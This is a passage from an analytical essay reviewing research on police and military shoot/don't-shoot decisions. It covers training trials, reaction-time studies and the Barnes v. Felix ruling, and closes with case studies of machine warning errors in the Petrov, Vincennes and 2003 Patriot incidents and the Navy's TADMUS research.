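A later trial did have a comparison group. Di Nota, Arpaia and colleagues shortened the course to one day for a police service in Ontario and reported the results in *Testing the Efficacy of a 1-Day Police Decision-Making and Autonomic Modulation Intervention* (2021). Officers spent an hour learning about stress and half an hour learning to use a breathing app that measured their pulse with an ear clip. They then went through seven live scenarios, practising the breathing before and after each.

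The researchers trained 82 officers and put 105 on a waiting list. Assignment depended on whether an officer's shifts allowed another day of training within two weeks, so it was not fully random. Among the trained officers, lethal-force errors, which included failing to shoot when necessary, fell from 3.7% of decisions to 1.9% immediately after the course and returned to 3.4% a year later. In the waiting-list group, they rose from 4.9% to 6.5% over the year. None of these differences was statistically significant.

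Di Nota and colleagues conclude that one day of training is too short. They may be right, but a benefit would have been hard to detect in this trial. An error rate of 3.7% among 82 officers in five scenarios is only about 15 errors. The test straight after the course was a single scenario with three decisions, so its 1.9% error rate is about five errors. With numbers this small, training could halve the error rate without producing a significant result. Only 65 of the 187 officers returned after a year, so the later figures are even less reliable.

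The course did not visibly calm the officers either. Their peak heart rates averaged 118 beats per minute in the scenarios before training and 139 in the test afterward. The test was an active-shooter exercise and probably more frightening than the earlier scenarios, so the increase doesn't prove that the breathing techniques failed.

The four-day study lacked a control group and the one-day trial had few errors to reduce, so comparing them provides poor evidence about how long training should last. In *A novel integrated training program for police pistol use*, Liang, Ji and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 80 police cadets to breathing exercises, mindfulness, both or neither. All three kinds of training lowered heart rate. The other outcomes were mindfulness scores and pistol-shooting performance, so the trial doesn't show whether calmer cadets would make fewer mistakes about whom to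 shoot.

### Practising how to hold back a shot

Some mistaken shots in the Dutch experiments came so quickly that officers seem to have fired based on what they expected. One possible remedy is to train officers to hold back a response. *Does stop-signal training improve response inhibition and reduce shooting errors*, a master's thesis (Rovers, 2019), describes an experiment by Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015) that tested this kind of training. Participants played a shooting game for two hours, trained for an hour on each of three days, and played again. Those who had practised withholding responses shot fewer civilians in the second game. A control group that had practised searching for objects on a screen did not improve.

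Nothing in that game threatened the players. Rovers recruited 44 university participants and added a mild threat, a 97-decibel burst of noise after errors with one of two opponents. Over six days, one group practised stopping responses they had already begun, in a computer game about footballs, while the other practised not responding to certain numbers. Both groups made fewer shooting errors afterwards, with no significant difference between them. Because everyone practised some form of restraint, the improvement may have come from the training or just from playing the shooting game a second time. Before training, the noise had no clear effect on how quickly people could stop a response, so the experiment was a weak test of inhibition under fear.

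A military course produced a more encouraging result in much harsher conditions. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021) studied 24 trainees who fought one another in pairs with painful training ammunition. The exercise lasted 28 minutes on average, including about five minutes of shooting, and each trainee was hit an average of 69 times. Their cortisol levels rose about sixfold, so the exercise was almost certainly stressful.

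Before and after the training, each trainee also had to clear a building containing an armed enemy, an unarmed person who behaved aggressively and an unarmed person who was passive. Trainees were less likely to fire on an unarmed person after the training. This is the outcome that matters, and it suggests that the Dutch failure may not apply to every kind of practice under threat. But Biggs and colleagues compared the same people before and after a course, so the improvement could have come from other lessons or from having already done the exercise once. They call their findings preliminary.

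The trainees also recalled their fights inaccurately. Immediately afterwards, they underestimated the number of hits they had taken by 43 on average, and thought the exercise had been about 13 minutes shorter than it was. An instructor who relies on trainees' accounts to work out why they shot someone could easily be misled.

### Learning where to look

Elite officers look at different things from rookies. Li and Cui describe an experiment in which 11 elite officers and 13 rookies faced a man who pulled out either a gun or a phone. When he pulled out a phone, rookies shot him 61.5% of the time and elite officers 18.2%. In most trials the rookies glanced at their own weapon late in the encounter, which left them less time to look at what the man was holding. The elite officers could have done better for many other reasons, including how the police selected them, but an instructor could teach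 rookies where and when to look.

In *Shoot or Don't Shoot? Tactical Gaze Control and Visual Attention Training*, Heusler and Sutter (2022) tested a 90-minute course for German police cadets. The course taught them to watch a suspect's hands and hips instead of his face, and to keep their pistols low until they had identified a threat. A comparison group spent the same time training for speed and accuracy. Before and after training, the cadets, using live ammunition, decided whether to shoot at a projected film of a suspect who drew either a pistol or something harmless, such as a passport. The table shows how many cadets changed from a wrong decision to a right one, or the reverse.

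| Suspect and change in decision | Gaze training (35 cadets) | Speed and accuracy training (25 cadets) |
|---|---|---|
| Armed: wrong to right | 12 | 3 |
| Armed: right to wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Unarmed: wrong to right | 9 | 10 |
| Unarmed: right to wrong | 1 | 2 |

Gaze training reduced misses by helping cadets shoot an armed man in time, but it was no better than ordinary firearms practice at preventing false alarms. Each cadet faced only one scored scene of each type per test, which is too few to measure anyone's sensitivity or criterion.

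Two later experiments with a similar course could not show whether it prevents wrongful shootings, because there were almost none to prevent. In *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios*, Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück (2024) randomly assigned 52 cadets to gaze or marksmanship training. The gaze group became faster at shooting and hitting armed suspects, but none of the cadets shot an unarmed suspect in either test. Experienced officers in *When failure is not an option* (2024) also became faster, but they made almost no wrong decisions to begin with.

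Practice at recognising objects seems more likely to reduce false alarms. In a randomised experiment by Li and Cui with 87 participants, one group spent 20 minutes telling guns from harmless objects, first in still pictures and then in videos. The control group did similar exercises with letters. In a later test, the trained group averaged 0.48 identification errors, compared with 1.34 for the control group. The trained group also looked directly at the object sooner and took no longer to decide.

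This looks like a real gain in sensitivity, and the skill resembles the one a reviewer uses to examine a video feed. However, the researchers did not threaten the participants, and Li and Cui mention no later test of whether the skill lasted.

### The Chicago experiment on considering other explanations

In *A Cognitive View of Policing* (2025), Oeindrila Dube, Sandy Jo MacArthur and Anuj Shah describe a course in Chicago that focused on how officers interpret what they see. They argue that police work demands so much attention that officers can settle on one explanation of a person's behaviour too early. A man who doesn't answer an order may be defiant, but he may also be deaf, drunk or confused. An officer who thinks only of defiance will probably see defiance in what the man does next.

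The course, called Situational Decision-Making or Sit-D, taught officers to notice when they were jumping to a conclusion and to look for other ways of reading the situation. Researchers randomly assigned 2,070 Chicago officers to take the course or continue with the department's usual training. The experiment was far larger than any of the laboratory trials, and it measured what officers did at work, where they did not know that a particular encounter would count as a test.

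In assessments after the course, trained officers considered more of the available evidence and came up with more explanations for a person's actions. In the four months after training, they used non-lethal force about 23% less than the other officers. They also made about 23% fewer discretionary arrests, which depend heavily on an officer's judgement, and arrested about 11% fewer Black people. Their overall level of activity did not change, so doing less police work does not explain these reductions. They were also less likely to be injured on duty.

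The 23% reduction in force is approximate. Most officers rarely use force, so even a trial with 2,070 of them depends on a limited number of incidents, especially over only four months. Police shootings are much rarer, and the trial could not show whether the course prevented any. Some of the reduction in force may also have come from the reduction in arrests, since an officer who decides not to arrest someone has less reason to grab or handcuff them. That would still be a benefit, but it would come from decisions about whether to arrest people rather than whether to use force.

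Random assignment makes these results much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. They also fit the experiments on dispatch messages, in which an early belief that a man was armed changed how people interpreted the object in his hand. A reviewer who has just read a machine's recommendation might benefit from the same habit, for example by naming one innocent explanation for a suspicious movement before approving an attack. But the Chicago experiment did not involve machine recommendations, and the habit takes time that a reviewer may not have.

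### Why an aimed gun may be too slow

In *Reasonableness and Reaction Time*, Blair, Pollock and colleagues (2011) tested the common assumption that an officer who is already aiming at an armed suspect can safely wait for him to move. Twenty-four men, most of them experienced tactical police officers, played the officers, and 30 criminal justice students played the suspects. Officer and suspect stood ten feet (three metres) apart in a classroom, with pistols that fired wax bullets. The officer aimed at the suspect and ordered him or her to drop the gun. Four in five suspects had instructions to try to shoot the officer, and the rest surrendered.

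Suspects who began with the gun pointing at the floor took an average of 0.36 seconds to raise it and fire. Officers fired an average of 0.38 seconds after the suspect first moved. When suspects began with the gun at their own head, as if threatening suicide, both sides averaged 0.40 seconds.

Of the 159 exchanges the researchers could analyse, the officer fired first in 39%, the suspect fired first in 49%, and they fired simultaneously in 12%. Even when officers fired first, they did so by less than 0.2 seconds, so the suspect would often still have fired. Suspects hit the officer in about half of the exchanges.

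The suspect has the advantage because he has already decided to shoot. The officer has to notice the movement, work out what it means and choose a response before pulling the trigger. Blair and colleagues cite research with officers in Tempe, Arizona, who took 0.31 seconds to fire when a light came on. About three quarters of that time went on mental processing and the rest on moving the finger. When officers had to interpret several rows of lights, they took 0.56 seconds, and 9% shot when they should have held fire.

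The classroom conditions helped the officers because the light was bright, nobody moved around, and every suspect visibly had a gun. An officer who also has to tell a gun from a phone would need longer. In the Dutch cannon experiment, where officers had to identify what a suspect was holding, correct shots took nearly half a second.

More encouragingly, officers in the experiment did not shoot any of the suspects who surrendered, in 48 exchanges. They could wait to see what the suspect did, but waiting often got them shot. If officers can only shoot early or accept that risk, better training can do little to help.

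### Distance, cover and a lowered gun

Blair and colleagues recommend that officers avoid standing close to an armed person without protection, not that they shoot everyone who holds a gun or even everyone who refuses to drop one. Stepping back makes the suspect's shot less likely to hit, though it does not make the officer react faster. Cover, such as a wall or a car's engine, has the same effect. The officer can then wait more safely for better evidence.

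The costs of errors introduced earlier show why. With A and M again as the costs of a false alarm and a miss, and p as the chance that the person is about to attack, shooting has the lower expected cost when:

p > A / (A + M)

If an officer in the open considers failing to shoot an attacker twice as bad as shooting someone who isn't attacking, the officer should shoot whenever the chance of an attack is above one third. If cover makes failing to shoot only half as bad as shooting wrongly, the threshold rises to two thirds. The officer should now hold fire in many cases that would have justified shooting before, despite being no braver or better at recognising threats. A soldier watching a checkpoint through a remote camera is in a similar position to the officer behind cover, unless delay would harm other people at the checkpoint.

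Officers often don't take cover. Blair and colleagues cite an analysis of 271 police shootings in Philadelphia between 1987 and 1992, in which no more than about a quarter of officers used it. Cover isn't always enough, either. In 2011, a sergeant in Conroe, Texas, took cover behind his car door and repeatedly ordered a man to put down a shotgun. The man shot the sergeant, who lost an eye.

Smaller changes in tactics can also help. Heusler and Sutter cite a simulator experiment in which officers who held their gun lower were less likely to shoot an unarmed person by mistake, with little loss of speed. A raised pistol can block an officer's view of the suspect's hands, and a lowered one takes slightly longer to fire, which gives the officer a moment to stop.

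In *Sitting duck or scaredy-cat* (Nieuwenhuys, Weber and colleagues, 2017), officers who stepped out of the line of fire before shooting were less anxious, had more time to aim and shot more accurately than those who fired first, but they were also more likely to be hit. The experiment concerned how to shoot an attacker, so it did not test whether the extra time improved decisions about whether to shoot.

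### De-escalation training in Louisville

De-escalation training teaches officers to apply the advice about distance and cover routinely throughout an encounter. The Police Executive Research Forum, an organisation of police leaders, developed a widely used American course called Integrating Communications, Assessment and Tactics (ICAT). ICAT teaches officers to slow an encounter down, keep a safe distance and talk, especially with people in a mental health crisis. It mainly concerns people who are unarmed or have a weapon other than a gun, so it does not directly address Blair's suspects, who had guns.

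Robin Engel and colleagues evaluated the course in Louisville, Kentucky, in *Assessing the Impact of De-escalation Training on Police Behavior* (2022). The police department trained groups of officers at different times, which let the researchers compare trained groups with groups not yet trained. After training, use-of-force incidents fell by about 28%, injuries to civilians by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%. The drop in officer injuries matters because officers often worry that waiting will get them hurt.

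This design, called a stepped wedge, is better than comparing one year with the next because it can partly separate the effect of training from changes that affect the whole city. It is weaker than the Chicago experiment because the department assigned groups instead of individuals. With few groups, an unrelated change in one part of the city can look like an effect of training. Trained and untrained officers may also have worked at the same incidents or discussed the course. Every group eventually took the course, so there was no untrained group for a long-term comparison.

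The force figures came from the department's records, which depend on officers reporting what they did. If the course made officers less willing to report minor force, the figures would fall even if officers used just as much of it. The fall in injuries makes that explanation less convincing, since injuries are harder to leave out of the records. As in Chicago, shootings were too rare to show whether the course prevented deaths.

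Studies of the courses in Louisville and Chicago both found that use of force fell by roughly a quarter, with no increase in injuries to officers. Each study covered only one city, and the two courses had different content. The laboratory trials of gaze and breathing training found no comparable reduction in wrongful shootings. The field courses may have done better because most police encounters last for minutes, which gives officers time to use what they learned.

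### *Barnes v. Felix* and the minutes before a shooting

Officers' legal reason to create more time depends on which part of an encounter a court examines. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that an officer's force must be reasonable from the perspective of an officer on the scene, without hindsight. Some lower courts later considered only the moment when the officer was in danger. Under this "moment of threat" rule, an officer who had needlessly run up to an armed man could win, because shooting might have been the only safe choice once the officer was close.

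*Barnes v. Felix* (2025) rejected that rule. In 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes because the car he was driving had unpaid tolls. When the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the sill of its open door. About two seconds later he fired the first of two shots into the car, and Barnes died. The lower courts considered only the seconds when Felix was clinging to the moving car, and ruled in his favour.

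The Supreme Court unanimously held that judges must consider all the circumstances, with no fixed limit on how far back they look. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that earlier events can count for or against an officer. An earlier threat, for example, could make an ambiguous movement more alarming, and earlier cooperation could make it less so.

The ruling was narrower than many critics of the police wanted. The Court did not decide whether a shooting can be unreasonable because the officer helped create the danger, or whether Felix had acted lawfully, and it returned the case to the lower courts. Four justices joined a separate opinion that stressed the danger to officers when a driver flees a traffic stop.

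*Barnes* still makes it easier to ask why an officer had only two seconds to decide. Blair and colleagues judged that an officer who shot a non-compliant armed man from ten feet away, with no cover, would probably have acted reasonably. They may be right about the shot itself, but after *Barnes* a court can no longer refuse to consider how the officer ended up that close without cover. The court may still decide that the approach was justified.

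### Whether soldiers can be debiased

Heller argues that it is almost impossible to debias soldiers. The 2015 Dutch experiment supports him most directly, since three weeks of practice did not remove the effect of threat on mistaken shootings. Other evidence suggests that gains from training can be fragile. Students who practised Correll's video game lost their improvement within two days, and the Canadian officers with more training were no less likely to shoot the suicidal man. Di Nota and colleagues mention research at three US police academies, where recruits had lost their early gains in defensive tactics by a later test.

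But "almost impossible" overstates what researchers have found. Military trainees fired on fewer unarmed people after the course that Biggs and colleagues studied, although the study had no separate control group. In a large randomised trial, the Chicago course changed how officers interpreted situations and reduced their use of force. It probably did not rid them of bias, but an organisation can reduce wrongful shootings without doing that.

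Heller's claim is most plausible for a soldier under direct attack. The Chicago officers could usually stop and think of another explanation, but a soldier facing an incoming missile or a gunman in the doorway cannot. The trial also measured police use of force, not decisions to kill in war. No field trial has tested whether a similar course reduces mistaken attacks by soldiers in combat.

Habits of restraint also vary between organisations. Heusler and Sutter cite research on Norwegian police, who tended to hold fire in real confrontations until a threat became an actual attack. They present this restraint as a danger to the officers, which it may be, but it also suggests that shooting early is not a fixed human response. Rules may matter as well as training. Blair and colleagues cite several studies in which American police departments with more restrictive and detailed policies had fewer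 shootings, though those departments may also differ in other ways.

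## Three military crews and their warning systems: 1983, 1988 and 2003

Military crews have had to judge machine warnings with little time and in possible danger. In 1983 a Soviet officer rejected a false warning of nuclear attack. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser shot down an airliner that the ship's radar system had tracked correctly. In 2003 American Patriot crews shot down a British jet and an American jet after their computers wrongly classified harmless signals as missiles.

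| Incident | Machine's output | Crew's response | Time available | Danger to the crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet early warning, 1983 | Wrong: five missile launches | Rejected it | Minutes | Nuclear attack, if the warning was true |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Right: a climbing aircraft | Acted on spoken reports of a descending one | 3 minutes 40 seconds for the captain | In a gun battle, with an apparent air attack |
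| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Wrong: a missile aimed at the battery | Accepted it | About one minute | Apparent attack on the crew itself |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Wrong: a ballistic missile | Readied the launchers, which fired automatically | Very short, as with any ballistic missile | Apparent missile attack |

### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. It was a tense time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier (National Park Service, *Stanislav Petrov*).

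Oko's computer reported the launch of an American Minuteman missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that the United States would have begun a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites. Ground radar showed nothing unusual, but it would have detected real missiles some minutes later than the satellites, so it could only confirm the judgment he had already made.

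The small number of missiles was strong evidence that the alarm was false. Suppose Petrov had at first thought the alarm equally likely to be true or false. If only one real attack in 100 would start with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the odds become 50 to 1 that the alarm is false. Petrov knew something about American strategy that the computer apparently did not take into account, and a reviewer needs that kind of knowledge to improve on a machine.

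Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet nuclear forces, disputes the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. On his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), he accepts Petrov's account of the night and praises his decision, but argues that Petrov had much less power over events than the claim implies.

The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov could neither approve a launch nor stop one. At least three higher command centres would have assessed the alarm, and only the top leadership could have acted on it. The Soviet Union also did not plan to launch its missiles on a warning alone. Podvig argues that its leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command to prepare the forces to retaliate, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

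Podvig is persuasive about Petrov's authority and Soviet plans, but less so when he says that someone higher up would certainly have recognised the alarm as false. He also writes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the attack, and Petrov did not know either. Some basic facts are also uncertain. One semi-official Russian account dates the incident to July, which Podvig thinks may be a mistake.

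Petrov was therefore an adviser whose opinion accompanied the machine's output, and he was neither in the loop nor on the loop for a nuclear launch. If Podvig is right about Soviet plans, wrongly reporting a false alarm would also have been less dangerous, because the country did not depend on launching before the first missiles landed. A ship's captain who wrongly dismisses an incoming aircraft may have no time to correct the mistake.

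### Seven minutes on the USS Vincennes

The Vincennes was a cruiser with Aegis, a system that combines radar tracking, displays and weapons control. On 3 July 1988 it was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and fighters used. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) is the fullest account of what followed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation and reconstructed events from the ship's data tapes and crew testimony.

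Aegis detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away at 10:17 a.m. Iranian time. The ship's identification supervisor checked the airline schedule, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. About three minutes after take-off, he reported that the aircraft was sending a military identification code the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. A crew member then labelled the aircraft "F-14" on a large screen.

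The military code probably came from another aircraft. Aegis recorded only a code that civilian aircraft use, but the supervisor was looking at a separate indicator, whose range setting did not automatically follow the aircraft he had selected. For almost 90 seconds it stayed set to the area around Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day could have allowed a signal from a military aircraft on the ground to reach the ship. Snopes states that no console showed the military code, which matches the recorded data but leaves out this indicator.

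About a minute later, Captain Will Rogers told his commander that he intended to shoot at the aircraft at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. An officer stood up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers waited because the ship had not detected any signals from a fighter's radar.

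Rogers fired when Flight 655 was about 10 miles away. The missiles hit the plane at 13,500 feet, while it was climbing inside its assigned air corridor, and all 290 people aboard died. The flight had lasted about seven minutes. Rogers had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, but General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, estimated that he really had less than one minute to decide.

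The danger was real, and the Vincennes had never been in combat before that day. The gunboats had fired on the ship's helicopter, and sailors reported small-arms fire at the ship. One of the Vincennes's two main guns had jammed, so the crew turned the ship sharply at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, the room where the crew tracked targets.

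Rogers also treated the aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility, but silence is useful evidence only if a harmless aircraft would probably have replied. The crew had sent repeated warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies, but Fogarty thought the airline pilot was probably too busy during the climb to monitor the civilian one. The warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and Snopes notes that the crew did not try the air traffic control frequencies, where an airliner was most likely to answer.

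### Reports of a descent that the ship never recorded

In the last minute before the launch, Rogers heard that the aircraft was descending towards his ship and gaining speed, but the Aegis tapes show that it climbed continuously. The table compares the recorded altitudes with what crew members later remembered.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Crew members' recollections |
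|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 feet |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 feet (one man), 7,700 feet (another) |
| 12 | 12,370 | Hearing that it had dropped by 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10, at launch | 12,950 | Between 6,000 and 10,000 feet |

The reports came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer whose job included passing on details of aircraft. His own console would have shown the altitude rising. He feared that the gunboat battle was distracting the officers from the aircraft, so he called out updates whenever the voice circuit was free, and by the end he was reportedly shouting.

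A Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist suggested that the coordinator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Once he was sure that an F-14 was attacking, he would have expected it to descend rather than climb. This resembles the experiments with dispatch messages, in which the word "armed" changed how people interpreted an object they saw later.

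Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation. The coordinator may have read out the aircraft's distance, which really was falling, and his listeners may have taken it for altitude. Or he may have confused the two numbers on his display. An overloaded person could make either mistake without expecting an attack, and a clearer display or stricter rules for speaking on the circuit might prevent it.

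The recollections are unreliable. Several men remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and Fogarty traced one of these memories to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the plane was falling towards the sea. At least some of the crew's evidence for a descent before the launch therefore came from after the missile hit. This doesn't explain all the recollections of a descent, because others remembered hearing warnings of one before Rogers fired.

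The number of people who believed the aircraft was descending is also weak evidence that it was. Three others supported the coordinator's report, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. If one report triples the odds of an attack, a second independent report triples them again, to nine times the original odds. Someone who only repeats the first report adds no evidence, even if the crew sounds more certain as a result.

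### How much stress explains

The medical specialists arrived after the formal hearings had ended, and nobody had measured the crew's stress during the battle. "Scenario fulfillment" is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation. The crew also faced danger, a deadline and heavy mental load at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from this incident which of them did the most harm.

A 1992 thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, whose abstract The Black Vault reproduces, offers organisational and contextual factors as an alternative to the emphasis on stress. The official investigation contains plenty of evidence for this view. The large screens could not show altitude. Too many people were using the main voice circuit, which kept degrading. Rogers's chief adviser on air threats also had to talk to headquarters by radio, and the officer filling his usual post was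 inexperienced and not yet fully qualified. The Navy had deployed the ship early, so it missed two exercises for the Persian Gulf.

These factors and stress can both be part of the explanation. Fear might lead one man to misreport an altitude, but the ship's organisation determined whether anyone would check his report. Crist pointed out that the chief adviser could have seen that the aircraft was climbing by glancing at the console in front of him. The adviser testified that he had relied on people he trusted instead of the data.

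Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistaken altitude mattered. Crist thought the adviser's last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one piece of information would have settled the matter. The timing partly supports Crowe, because Rogers had said he intended to shoot about two minutes before he heard of any descent. But Rogers had then held fire at 20 miles, so he was still open to evidence, and a correct report of a climb might have persuaded him to wait longer.

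The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, also heard the Vincennes identify the aircraft as an F-14, but their captain judged it no threat to his ship. He noted that it was at 11,000 feet, would not pass close to the Sides and was emitting no fighter radar, and that F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Two of his crew thought it was a civilian flight. The comparison is imperfect because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides and its captain was not fighting gunboats, but those differences may explain why he judged it better.

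Policy had also made American captains readier to shoot. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark, which did not defend itself, and 37 sailors died. The revised rules of engagement emphasised that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. In signal detection terms, the Navy had asked captains to lower their criterion, the amount of evidence they needed before firing, so some additional false alarms were predictable.

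Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, but also that a captain who had relied only on the Aegis data might not have fired. Both judgments can be true, but the first came from within the US military, which had an interest in defending its captain. The Pentagon had already made serious mistakes in Rogers's favour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists the Pentagon's early claims that the airliner was diving and outside its corridor, which Fogarty's findings contradicted.

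### The Tornado and the one-minute decision

In 1988 the crew of the Vincennes failed to use correct data from their warning system, while Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 trusted incorrect data from theirs.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

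The computer classified missiles mainly by how they flew. Its criteria were broad enough to include a descending jet because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery also sent the Tornado a request for an encrypted identification code and got no reply, probably because the jet's equipment had lost power without warning the aircrew.

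The crew had little other information to compare with the display. The battery had not loaded an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, which could have provided a second check. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters through a radio relay with another battery. The British board of inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

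The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew's training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. Even without such training, a crew that believes a missile is about to hit its own radar will find it hard to wait.

American and British officials emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed transponder and said the Patriot crew had followed the rules. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). The British explanation is more complete, because the transponder failure would have been less dangerous if the computer's criteria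 had been narrower or the crew better informed.

Accounts differ on how much the crew controlled the launch. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile, while Hawley puts more emphasis on Patriot's automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described the operating procedure during the war as largely automatic. On either account, the crew had been trained to trust the computer and had a minute to decide whether it was wrong.

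### An order to get ready that fired a missile

After the Tornado's loss, commanders added a human check. Hawley explains that they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, radar interference created a false track that Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare to fire and had either forgotten or never known that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, but its seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

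The new check should have put a person in the loop, but that person gave an order intended only as preparation, and the machine executed it as a command to fire. An approval provides no review if the person does not know they are giving it. A separate command to fire could have prevented the confusion, even with a crew that was no calmer or more experienced.

Military investigators blamed the soldiers more. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that they found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight and argues that the crews did what their training and commanders had encouraged. His argument is convincing for the order to ready the launchers, but a crew can follow its training and still break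 a particular rule.

### Rare errors and frequent false alarms

Patriot's computers rarely misclassified an aircraft as a missile, but a substantial share of Patriot's engagements were mistakes. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the war and nine engagements of real Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot also shot down two aircraft by mistake, which is about one in every 20,000 flights but 18% of its 11 engagements.

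The second figure is the relevant one for someone about to approve a launch. In the earlier formula for the gain from review, e is 2/11 for these 11 engagements, so (1 − e)/e is 4.5. If all errors counted equally, review would have helped as long as a crew was more than 4.5 times as likely to block a mistaken launch as a justified one. That seems achievable for a well-informed crew. But if letting a ballistic missile through is ten times as bad as shooting down a friendly jet, that ratio would have to be more than 45.

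The Board recommended more operator involvement and changes to the software, displays and training. It also recommended better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft, to reduce mistakes before they reached an operator. It did not oppose automation itself, because a heavy missile attack could require it.

Hawley reports that the Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications, but did not substantially lengthen the courses. In later tests of software upgrades, similar mistakes still occurred, especially when events departed from the script. Immediately after the second shootdown, the Air Force had taken away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. That prevented further mistakes but, in Hawley's view, effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive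 too quickly for a crew to get permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty recommended letting crews show altitude on the large screens and making the identification indicator follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted exercises in which some targets flew like airliners, so that crews could practise holding fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. The tests might exclude people clearly unsuited to the job, but they would not help a capable operator read a confusing display.

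The incident also led to a long research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, who worked on its training system, trace the programme to both the Vincennes and the Stark. The Vincennes crew fired at a harmless aircraft, while the Stark crew failed to fire at a dangerous one. Making crews more reluctant to fire could prevent the first error but cause the second. To prevent both, the Navy had to help crews tell threats from non-threats, raising their sensitivity instead of just moving their criterion.

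Researchers began by observing teams in a laboratory version of a ship's combat information centre, recording their responses and the kinds of errors they made. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the prototype display that came out of this work, which was meant to support two ways of thinking. In recognition-primed reasoning, an officer matches the situation to a familiar pattern. In explanation-based reasoning, the officer looks for a story that accounts for the evidence. The second could have helped the crew of the Vincennes, because their belief that an F-14 was attacking did not explain the aircraft's steady climb.

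The prototype had six modules that combined data so officers had less to remember and work out. Before building it, the researchers tested experienced officers in tense peacekeeping scenarios near a coast, where civilian and military traffic mix, and found that existing systems served them poorly. The test gave them good reason to redesign the display, but it could not show that the new display led to better decisions.

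Training developed alongside the display. McCarthy and her colleagues' system was an interactive course that taught sailors facts and procedures at their own pace. Smaller budgets and crews had increased the need for training aboard ship. After the programme's first seven years, Johnston, Paris and Smith set out plans in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* to study the display and team training together. This was sensible because a clear display does not help if nobody questions a shouted report that contradicts it.

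Better displays and training courses do not guarantee that a crew will use them well. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was accompanying and narrowly missed another. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found a rapid series of mistakes, after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. These causes resembled those Fogarty had found, though one incident cannot show whether decades of research reduced such errors overall.

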